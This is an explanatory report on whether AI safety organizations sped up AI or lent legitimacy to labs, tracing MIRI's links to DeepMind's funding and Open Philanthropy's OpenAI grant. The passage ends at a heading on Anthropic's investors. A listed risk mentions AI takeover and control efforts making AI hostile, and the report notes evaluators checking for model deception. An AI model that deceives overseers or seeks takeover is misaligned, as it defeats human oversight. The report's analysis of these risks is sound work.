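# Counting capability spillovers and harms in the track records of AI safety organizations

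## What it means to count harms against a safety organization

AI safety organizations are groups, mostly nonprofits, that try to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. Some study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, fund research, or do field-building (bringing people, money and attention to the subject). Critics, many of them from inside the field, argue that several of these groups have also made AI more dangerous. They cite nonprofits and donors that helped start frontier labs (the companies developing the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and safety research that ended up improving commercial products.

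A safety nonprofit's website lists its papers, and citation counts give a rough idea of how much other researchers used them. Nobody keeps a similar list of harms. If a conversation at a nonprofit's conference led to a new AI company, or a safety technique made a chatbot good enough to sell, the consequences came years later at another organization and were mixed with the effects of many other people's decisions. Their size also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

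### The terms

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how fast they develop, that results from work meant to improve safety. The usual example is training on human preferences, in which researchers ask people which of two answers they like better and train the model towards the kind they choose. Some researchers hoped to teach models human values this way, but people also like answers from a smarter model, so this training can raise general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers, gives this example and calls such spillovers "capabilities externalities". It distinguishes improvements that raise a model's score on a safety test without changing its general ability from those that raise both. The overall safety effect of the second kind is unclear, because a more able model may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage. Spillover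 is avoidable in at least some areas. In anomaly detection, the guide's own example, a system learns to flag inputs unlike those it trained on, and some methods improve detection without making the model generally more capable.

Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability, measured in days or months. Suppose a lab would have worked out a training method on its own in June, and a safety group publishes the method in March. The group has brought that method forward by three months, but it has probably brought AI as a whole forward by much less, since a shortage of chips or data would have held the lab up anyway.

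A legitimacy harm occurs when an organization's involvement makes a risky product or company look safer or better supervised than it is. For example, a lab might give outside testers a few days with a new model and then mention them in the launch announcement. Customers and officials may take this as approval, even if the testers didn't have time to finish.

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a nonprofit introduces a founder to his first investor, and the two would have met two months later anyway, the introduction made them meet two months sooner, however large the company grows. A related idea is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon.

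An organization is net negative if it has done more harm than good overall, by a stated measure and compared with a stated alternative. A group that trained fifty safety researchers but also brought AI forward by a month could be net negative if the measure is the risk of catastrophe, and net positive if the measure is lives saved by earlier medical advances. The result depends just as much on what the group's staff would have done without it. They might have gone into teaching, or they might have joined a frontier lab and sped up AI more than the group did.

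### Why people disagree about acceleration

Most people who count acceleration as a harm think that safety work is behind and needs time to catch up. Faster progress leaves less time for research and for building institutions that could supervise the technology. The worry extends to abilities that safety researchers want AI systems to have. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that better reasoning about vague conceptual questions would help alignment research, but would probably also speed up AI development in general, leaving less time for plans that need it. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* sets a fairly low threshold for concern. It argues that for anyone who gives unaligned AI more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is bad and could be justified only in extreme circumstances.

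The wish for more time has spread well beyond the nonprofits. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", according to the text the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An earlier open letter from the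 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it. That letter had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described it. None of these appeals includes an estimate of how much a month is worth, and losing a month in 2012, when few people were working on safety, may not have done the same harm as losing one in 2026.

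People who expect large benefits from AI can score the same month as a gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest model a person has 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, yields medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching beats never launching whenever

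(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years in place of 40, the same sum would allow a risk of up to a third.

Bostrom then allows the launch to be delayed while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is zero when the initial risk is low, and usually a few years when it is high. For many settings he favours moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so even under his assumptions acceleration is more valuable early than late. He also leaves future generations out of the calculation. Counting them makes extinction far worse than delay, and Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could then be worthwhile. The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration "abhorrent"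 in present circumstances.

A few months may also hardly matter. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from their spread through the economy, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. If hospitals take years to adopt a method, its arrival in March instead of June changes little for patients, and a safety group that caused the difference did little harm or good. AI researchers don't agree on the best pace either. When surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) about which pace of progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, they disagreed on whether faster or slower would be better, though few wanted a pace very different from the pace at the time. Those answers predate most of the progress that alarmed the signatories of 2026.

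Safety researchers have also disagreed with each other. In a forum post written some years before "Pacing the Frontier", Hobbhahn and Räuker described a spectrum of four positions: avoid all acceleration, accept a little as a side effect of useful research, seek control of the leading technology to decide who gets it, or speed everything up. A person's position depends on how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI will arrive, how reckless the other developers are, and how much a small safety community can change the pace. To gauge the last factor, they searched for papers from 2021 and found 533 on safety against at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning, a little over 1 in 100. A field that small could hardly drive progress through the volume of its research. But paper counts are a poor guide to the more serious allegations, because a single introduction or grant can help start a company.

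Some researchers went further and argued that early acceleration can make AI safer. They said that holding back progress now leaves an "overhang" of easy improvements, which developers will later make all at once, when models are more powerful and sudden jumps more dangerous. In *What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay, former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo criticizes this argument. Using up an overhang early slows later progress only if something else, such as the supply of chips, then limits it. Ngo complains that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until almost nothing was left to limit progress.

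Even so, Ngo writes that he is not confident that acceleration has been bad for the world. He objects to people with power producing the opposite of what they intended. This standard differs from net harm and is easier for a critic to apply. An organization that believed faster AI was dangerous but made AI faster failed by its own standards, whether or not Bostrom is right about the benefits.

### A list of ways to do harm, and two guesses at the odds

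In June 2026 Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collected the downside risks that he personally took seriously and posted them on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. There are eight:

- Governance work produces bad regulation, worsens conflict between great powers, or shifts power towards governments that abuse it or individuals who misuse AI.
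- Activists turn people against the cause.
- Work that prevents a takeover by AI makes a takeover by humans more likely, which could be worse.
- Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile.
- Future AI systems turn out to matter morally, so that controlling them does serious harm.
- Misleading or weak safety work gives a false sense of security, or helps companies with "safety-washing".
- The field becomes less honest and thinks less carefully as it grows and turns professional.
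- Safety work speeds up AI, through technical results, recruits, funding or publicity.

Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers suggested other harms. Geoffrey Miller considered safety-washing the most significant risk, and accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting idealistic young people for what amounts to corporate virtue-signalling. Jamie Harris raised the opposite concern to acceleration, that safety work might delay AI's benefits or prevent them altogether. Schmied, using a different measure of harm, replied that a delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which gives most weight to the very distant future.

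Schmied opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked for years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and then joined Anthropic. In an October 2025 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to help or was closer to 51%. Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He meant that the chance that work on AI does good is above 50%, but by less than one percentage point. Out of context, the remark can sound as if he expects safety work to do harm.

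He was also judging one person's choices by their effects over billions of years. For narrower aims he thought 60/40 more reasonable, and for an expansion of the whole field he expected better than 51/49, because the errors of many separate projects partly cancel. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing the same amount of harm, and their outcomes were independent, the helpful projects would outnumber the harmful ones with a probability of about 98%. Safety organizations are less independent than that because many share donors and assumptions, and the mistakes they share don't cancel.

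In a footnote, Schmied guesses that the field has been net positive so far with a probability of "maybe 60%", though he says he has no properly considered view and would easily change the number. Karnofsky's figure is about what a person choosing a project can expect, while Schmied's is about the past record of a whole field. Both are personal judgements without data behind them, and neither is enough to judge any particular organization.

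### The alleged channels, and the organizations

A safety group can cause acceleration most directly by inspiring or funding a lab. The Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first organizations devoted to the dangers of machines smarter than people. DeepMind's founders had dealings with people in its circle. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was for years the largest donor to AI safety, and it also gave money to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought safety advocates together with leading AI researchers.

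Groups can also release models themselves. EleutherAI, which volunteers started on Discord in 2020, trained open-weight language models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

The classic capability spillover occurs when safety researchers publish a useful technique. Much of the argument concerns safety researchers at OpenAI who helped develop the method of training on human preferences. Spillover may be hard to avoid when the safety problem is difficult. *When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that a system that learns people's values from examples may need a very good model of human psychology. Such a model would have many other uses.

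Safety research can bring deployment forward even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes this argument in a passage collected in *Quotes*, a compilation of warnings about safety work that backfires. Company leaders are unlikely to deploy a system with a safety problem they can see and understand. Once researchers solve that problem, the leaders deploy the system, which leaves less time to solve problems the leaders haven't noticed. The argument assumes that leaders delay deployment over problems they can see, and that dangerous hidden problems remain.

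Safety organizations can cause legitimacy harms by lending credibility. The disputes over these harms are about pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. METR, a Californian nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, measures what AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research, a London group that Hobbhahn later co-founded, looks for signs that models deceive their developers or users.

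Finally, an organization may build a test that developers then train towards. The organization can use a hard test to warn the public about what models can do, but a lab can also use it as a target and to check its progress. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, have both produced such tests.

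## The Singularity Institute and the founding of DeepMind

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, became one of the world's leading AI labs. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in 2010. Legg was an AI researcher who popularized the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. Critics of the Singularity Institute trace part of DeepMind's origins to the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2010 thought that AGI could kill everyone. They say that he interested Legg in AGI with a talk in 2000, and that in 2010 he introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder whose venture firm made the first big investment in the company.

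### An institute that wanted AI sooner

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to a strategy update from its successor, MIRI (2024). They saw no reason to wait because they assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make AI friendly and decided that he had been completely wrong. The institute turned to alignment around 2003.

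The change was more gradual than a single date suggests. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's first tax filings already gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it published guidelines on friendliness in June 2001. Yudkowsky changed his mind some time between 2000 and 2003. The institute's 2007 mission statement still included developing safe AGI, and in 2008 it made a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

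Only one of the events that critics cite, the talk in 2000, came before the turn. If it brought Legg into the field, that was what Yudkowsky wanted at the time, so the talk is poor evidence that safety work backfires. The introduction to Thiel came about seven years after the turn. If it brought AGI closer, a safety organization helped produce what it feared, which is the kind of failure Richard Ngo objects to.

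### From the talk to the investment

The talk is the worst-documented part of the story. Wei Dai repeated in 2025 that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI there, but he was relying on another article. Even if the claim is right, the talk may not be why Legg spent his career on AGI, and he had other people to learn from. The blogger millicosm, in *Book Review*, places him in a circle that included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter as well as Yudkowsky.

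Legg's partnership with Hassabis is better documented. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells the company's history through a biography of Hassabis, who gave Mallaby long access. In an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby said that Legg and Hassabis met at a safety lecture. In another interview, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), he said that a 2009 talk by Legg "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In it, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he turned the question back on them, almost giggling. Worry about AI helped bring the founders together, but by 2009 that worry was no longer confined to one nonprofit.

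The institute's clearest contribution was the Singularity Summit, a conference it ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Timelines dates the 2010 meeting to 14 and 15 August in San Francisco. JPT's magazine feature *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis, then 34, walking nervously to a podium beside San Francisco Bay on an August afternoon that year, a place and month that match the Summit's.

Thiel had known the institute for years by then. He matched donations to it, up to $100,000, in a fundraiser that began in December 2005, and he joined its board of advisors the following February. In Mallaby's account, as millicosm retells it, Hassabis and Legg went to America to find their first investor. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and also spoke to Thiel, so the account probably comes from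 people who were there, though they were recalling events from more than ten years earlier.

Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction are unknown. Wei Dai looked for an explanation online and found none. Yudkowsky may have seen DeepMind as part of a safety strategy, hoping that founders who took the danger seriously would do better than whoever came next, or he may just have been polite to two visitors at his own conference.

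Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2 million in DeepMind at a valuation of $4 million and got half the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to the institute, has said that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, correcting some accounts that name him as an original backer.

### Sam Altman's compliment

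On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. A press article from that spring, *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), raised the possibility that Altman was trolling.

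The post is weak evidence about DeepMind. Altman ran a competing company, had no part in DeepMind's first funding round and didn't say how he knew about it. He also had something to gain, because Yudkowsky was one of the best-known critics of companies like OpenAI, and a critic looks less credible if he helped create what he condemns. Altman wasn't confessing to anything either, since he thinks the benefits of AGI are worth the risks and so sees acceleration as an achievement.

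Altman is a better witness to OpenAI's founding, because he was there. But two months before the post, Yudkowsky had told him on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Any influence Yudkowsky had on Altman's decision in 2015 probably came through his writing or through other people.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have welcomed the credit. On a podcast that February, he said he had cried alone late at night after OpenAI's creation because he took it as a sign of how humanity would handle AI. Forum users sometimes say that he has admitted to helping create both labs. One user who tried to recall such an admission instead recalled a remark in which Yudkowsky blamed Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-founder, for ending a period when everyone was getting along. Yudkowsky's distress is good evidence that he didn't want this outcome, but he could still have helped cause it.

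### Building friendly AI, or talking about it

The institute also hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself, and some critics think this ambition contributed to the race. Wei Dai had argued against the plan since 2004, and in 2025 he reopened the debate by criticizing the version from around 2013, in which MIRI or a group close to it would create a friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He argues that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and that people could have seen this at the time. This is his reply to the most likely defence of the plan, that nobody could know how hard alignment was until someone tried.

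A small team would have had to settle disputed questions of ethics and build its answers into the machine. It could also have missed dangers nobody had thought to look for. If it succeeded, a few people would have held enormous power, having exposed the whole world to the risk without its agreement. Wei Dai compares the problem to cryptography, where researchers publish proofs that a system is secure for the entire field to check. Some of those systems were still found insecure years later because a proof relied on a false assumption. A small group working quickly and in secret would have had far less scrutiny, on a harder problem.

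He also thinks the institute's participation sped up the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention. His alternative was to increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, for instance through embryo selection, and to delay AI until they had grown up and could work on the problem.

Other participants disputed how firm the plan had been. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected when Wei Dai first described it as a plan to take over the world, and Wei Dai softened the wording. MIRI's 2013 mission statement also supports a weaker reading. It puts research, raising awareness and advice first, and includes building a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary", though this wording does not rule out MIRI joining the race to build one.

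Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, described his reply as about three-quarters his honest opinion and a quarter devil's advocacy. He separates Yudkowsky's attempt to build friendly AI from his efforts to tell people loudly that superintelligence was possible, important and dangerous. Byrnes doubts that the attempt to build friendly AI did much to speed up AI. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind to beat the institute to superintelligence. He guesses that Hassabis expected the institute to fail and saw it as a safety group with nothing relevant to offer on capabilities. DeepMind's technical approach was also very different.

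Byrnes sees a strong case, at first sight, that the publicity brought superintelligence closer, since people who hear that a technology could be extremely dangerous also hear that it could be extremely powerful. But the publicity also helped create the field of alignment. He has mixed feelings about the overall result but leans towards approving of it, because he thinks people should generally be told when their lives are at risk.

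Byrnes also objects to judging the institute's plan by its faults alone, because any project to build superintelligence would face unsettled ethics, hidden dangers, concentrated power and a public that never agreed to it. He thinks that someone will eventually build it, and that a large government project would do no better than MIRI would have, and probably much worse. He is equally sceptical of Wei Dai's alternative, because more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research along with safety research. If Byrnes is wrong and governments could have prevented superintelligence for a long time, the institute's plan looks much worse.

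The record on DeepMind supports Byrnes. The institute's engineering produced little. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, and it had moved away from OpenCog by 2010. Neither project appears in the accounts of DeepMind's founding, which involve a talk, a conference and an introduction. The institute's engineering and outreach did overlap, since a group that says it will build a superintelligence gets more attention than one that only worries about it. But the institute could have dropped its building plans in 2005 and still held the Summit at which Hassabis spoke.

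This makes the charge more awkward for safety groups in general. A group can avoid Wei Dai's criticisms by not trying to build AGI, but it can hardly warn people about AGI without drawing attention to it. In 2004 Wei Dai himself advised the institute to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI, the activity Byrnes thinks may have sped things up.

Wei Dai's claim that the plan crowded out better strategies is harder to check. He recalls a document by Justin Shovelain that argued for improving human intelligence before building AI. Most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed, or nearly did, but the idea didn't catch on. Wei Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for friendly AI was partly responsible, but says he has no direct evidence.

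### DeepMind without the institute

Hassabis didn't get his ambition from the institute. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had been determined to build powerful AI since he was about 17, after reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He would have been happy to do it at a university if he had thought that possible. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, posted on LessWrong, quotes a line that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg was closer to that crowd, but millicosm describes him as a believer long before he met Hassabis. By August 2010 both men wanted to build AGI and needed money.

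Few investors would fund AGI, which made an introduction to one who might more valuable. Computers in 2010 could not reliably recognize a photograph of a cat, and Mallaby says most people thought a company like DeepMind was nuts. London had few venture capitalists who would consider it. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Even Founders Fund might have refused if it had voted on investments, as most venture firms do. Thiel thought voting produced a portfolio of companies nobody objected to, so he let individual partners back what they believed in.

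But Founders Fund had its own reasons to invest. Luke Nosek, the partner who pushed the deal through, had championed the firm's very successful investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. He was so taken with Hassabis that he overcame his colleagues' doubts about a company in London and promised to fly there for board meetings. Thiel liked contrarian bets. He also thought that founders with a mission usually have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was an AGI company.

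Yudkowsky's role in introducing Hassabis to Thiel was fairly easy to replace. Hassabis was already in California looking for money, and he spoke at the Summit, which was run by the institute, a nonprofit Thiel had supported for almost five years. Someone else there could have introduced them. The Summit itself would have been harder to replace, because few other events brought rich investors together with people who took AGI seriously. Thiel's years with the institute may also have made him more willing to listen. If so, the institute deserves more credit or blame than it would for the introduction alone, but Thiel had other motives, so it is hard to say how much more.

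How long would DeepMind have waited without the institute? Perhaps only weeks, if Nosek or Thiel had met Hassabis some other way on the same trip. If the founders had to piece together smaller sums from people like Gammon, it might have taken a year. In the worst case they would have waited until investors' views of AI changed. That happened in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's lab in Toronto, set off a rush for AI talent. A person who gives a one-month delay a 50% chance, and delays of one and two years 25% each, should expect DeepMind to have started about nine and a half months later:

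0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 24 = 9.5 months.

These probabilities are guesses. If the two-year delay is given 50% and the others 25% each, the estimate rises to about fifteen months. A long delay might also have prevented the company from being founded, since by 2013 Google or Facebook could have hired its founders and the researchers they needed.

AI as a whole would have lost less time than DeepMind. AlexNet came from Toronto, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind's first famous result, a system that learned to play Atari games, came in December 2013. Most of DeepMind's money came later and from other sources. Founders Fund backed out of leading the third round but still took part, and *Book review* reports that by late 2012 Thiel found the company too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. Google bought DeepMind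 for about $650 million in 2014 and then spent close to $10 billion on its research over ten years, according to Mallaby. The first $2 million was tiny by comparison, but without it DeepMind might not have lasted long enough to attract Google.

The effect on safety also depends on who would have led the field instead. Some forum users argue that DeepMind and OpenAI were better leaders than the likely alternatives, such as a financial firm or the research division of a big technology company. Hassabis did negotiate with Google for an oversight committee as well as a price. But millicosm calls that plan a complete failure because the committee no longer exists and Google has fully absorbed DeepMind. If the institute's influence gave DeepMind more safety-minded founders, they still failed to keep the oversight they had negotiated.

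DeepMind may have sped up AI most by prompting Musk and Altman to start OpenAI. Mallaby told Mounk that their early discussions in 2015 were all about being safer than DeepMind. If DeepMind hadn't existed, or had been younger and less impressive, they might have started OpenAI later or not at all. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, in which case Thiel's $2 million investment in 2010 mainly affected who took part. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and thinks that Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons of their own. If so, the investment could have mattered a great deal, but only because Musk and Altman decided to start OpenAI five years later.

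## Safety donors and conferences behind OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI safely. Donors who worried about AI helped fund it, and some of them later invested in Anthropic. Their support is easier to check than the influence of a talk, because funders publish their grants and companies announce their investors.

A user of a forum for AI safety researchers listed the main funding and indirect support for AI labs and asked what would have happened without them. The funding list includes early investments in DeepMind by Tallinn and Musk, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, and investments in Anthropic by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The indirect support list includes the Singularity Summit, the Future of Life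 Institute's 2015 conference, which Musk attended, and job recommendations from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The user suggested starting with the funding because it is easy to get vague about the rest.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Galef (2015) reports in *AI Conference* that it brought leading AI builders from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find research that would increase AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. The conference's clearest result was funding for that research. Open Philanthropy recounts that Musk afterwards announced a $10 million donation to the institute for a global programme on keeping AI beneficial, and that the institute soon invited researchers to apply.

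Critics also point out that Musk co-founded OpenAI eleven months after the conference, but there is little evidence that the conference led him to do so. He had already invested in DeepMind and knew the arguments about dangerous AI. Emails made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, suggest a different motive. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, built it first.

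The conference may still have strengthened Musk's interest or introduced him to researchers he later wanted to hire. But he and Altman hardly needed the institute's help to find backers. Fortune (2018) lists LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the startup investor Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel among OpenAI's creators, with Amazon and Infosys as corporate supporters. If the institute had cancelled the meeting, the safety researchers who shared Musk's $10 million would probably have lost more than OpenAI would have.

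### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

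Open Philanthropy made the grant to OpenAI partly because it thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also wanted to make safety a respectable subject and a better career for AI researchers. Its prediction about OpenAI turned out to be accurate. But in its public explanation, Open Philanthropy didn't mention that the grant might speed up AI, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It expected AI progress to be good for society on the whole, which may be why it didn't count faster progress as a harm.

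Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't make the decision to fund OpenAI wrong, but the people best placed to warn Karnofsky against it worked there.

In 2024, answering Musk's claims, OpenAI wrote that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, the grant made up somewhat more than a fifth of everything donated. It was less than 3% of the more than $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced, but much of that money was only promised.

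Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That was an eighth of its grant to OpenAI. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted the donor's endorsement. He reasoned that $30 million would mean little to an organization with a billion dollars behind it. By paying for a seat, the biggest donor in AI safety was publicly treating OpenAI as a safety project. In this report's terms, Hoffman was alleging a legitimacy harm.

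Hoffman's argument and the charge of acceleration are in tension. If OpenAI could easily have drawn on the promised billion, the grant bought mostly goodwill and did little to speed up its work. If OpenAI was living on the $135 million or so that arrived, the cash mattered, and OpenAI had an ordinary reason to accept it. Someone who later reviewed the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky described Altman's attitude as relaxed, saying he would have loved Open Philanthropy to join but would have had no hard feelings if it didn't. This fits Hoffman's view that OpenAI wasn't short of money, though not necessarily his view of what it wanted.

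### OpenAI without the grant

The grant cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, which happened fifteen months earlier. The same person saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without it. They thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner and held its next fundraising earlier than 2019, when it raised money and created a for-profit arm. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more.

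A sceptic on the forum replied that groundbreaking research depends on luck, and that money buys more attempts. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of an impressive model that attracts large investors. With $100 million, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and another $30 million raises it to about 73%. With $1 billion already available the chance is above 99.99%, and the grant makes no difference worth mentioning. So on this model too, everything depends on whether the founders' billion was really there.

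The model probably overstates the grant's harm. To keep going, OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise a smaller sum at a lower valuation, not one spectacular success. Vicarious, another AI company of the time, raised many rounds of funding with an exciting story and modest milestones. If OpenAI had run out of money early, it might have turned to commercial investors in 2018 instead of 2019, which could have sped it up. It is therefore uncertain whether the grant made OpenAI faster or slower.

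The grant's effect on who worked at OpenAI may have been larger. One defender of the grant guessed that people motivated by effective altruism or concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working there, an estimate he said was higher than most. He also thought that most of them would have gone there anyway. If they brought AI forward by one year and the endorsement accounted for 2% of that, the grant brought it forward by about a week. Nobody has measured either number, but a week is much more than defenders of the grant usually have in mind. One of them proposed a trade in which the grant made the race 0.001% faster, which is about 53 minutes over ten years, and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment.

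### What the seat achieved

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Defenders say he kept safety and governance on the agenda and got the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. That is plausible but almost impossible to check, since few outsiders know what the board would have discussed without him. OpenAI created its for-profit arm while he was on the board. His presence may have improved the arm's terms, but it didn't keep OpenAI out of commercial competition.

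In July 2023, one forum user thought the grant to OpenAI had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over the next four years. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Another user noted that training compute was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 300-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was to receive the computing power. Karnofsky had already left OpenAI's board two years before the promise.

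OpenAI's board used its real power only once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021, voted to remove him. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. So a safety funder could place people in formal control of a frontier lab, but employees and investors could overrule them.

Musk fared even worse than Open Philanthropy, though he gave OpenAI more money, helped found it and sat on its board until 2018. He later sued, claiming that his early communications with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust, and that they breached it by taking sole control of the for-profit arm away from the nonprofit's board (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk's money came without conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI said he was suing because he couldn't have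 the company to himself, according to Scripps News.

In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the form. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI kept faith with its donors, or that it got away with betraying them.

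In an interview, Karnofsky agreed that acceleration is bad, other things being equal, but defended the grant because he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. His defence depends on which company that would have been. If it had been Google, with no serious rival, the field might have been less concerned about safety but also slower.

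### The first investors in Anthropic

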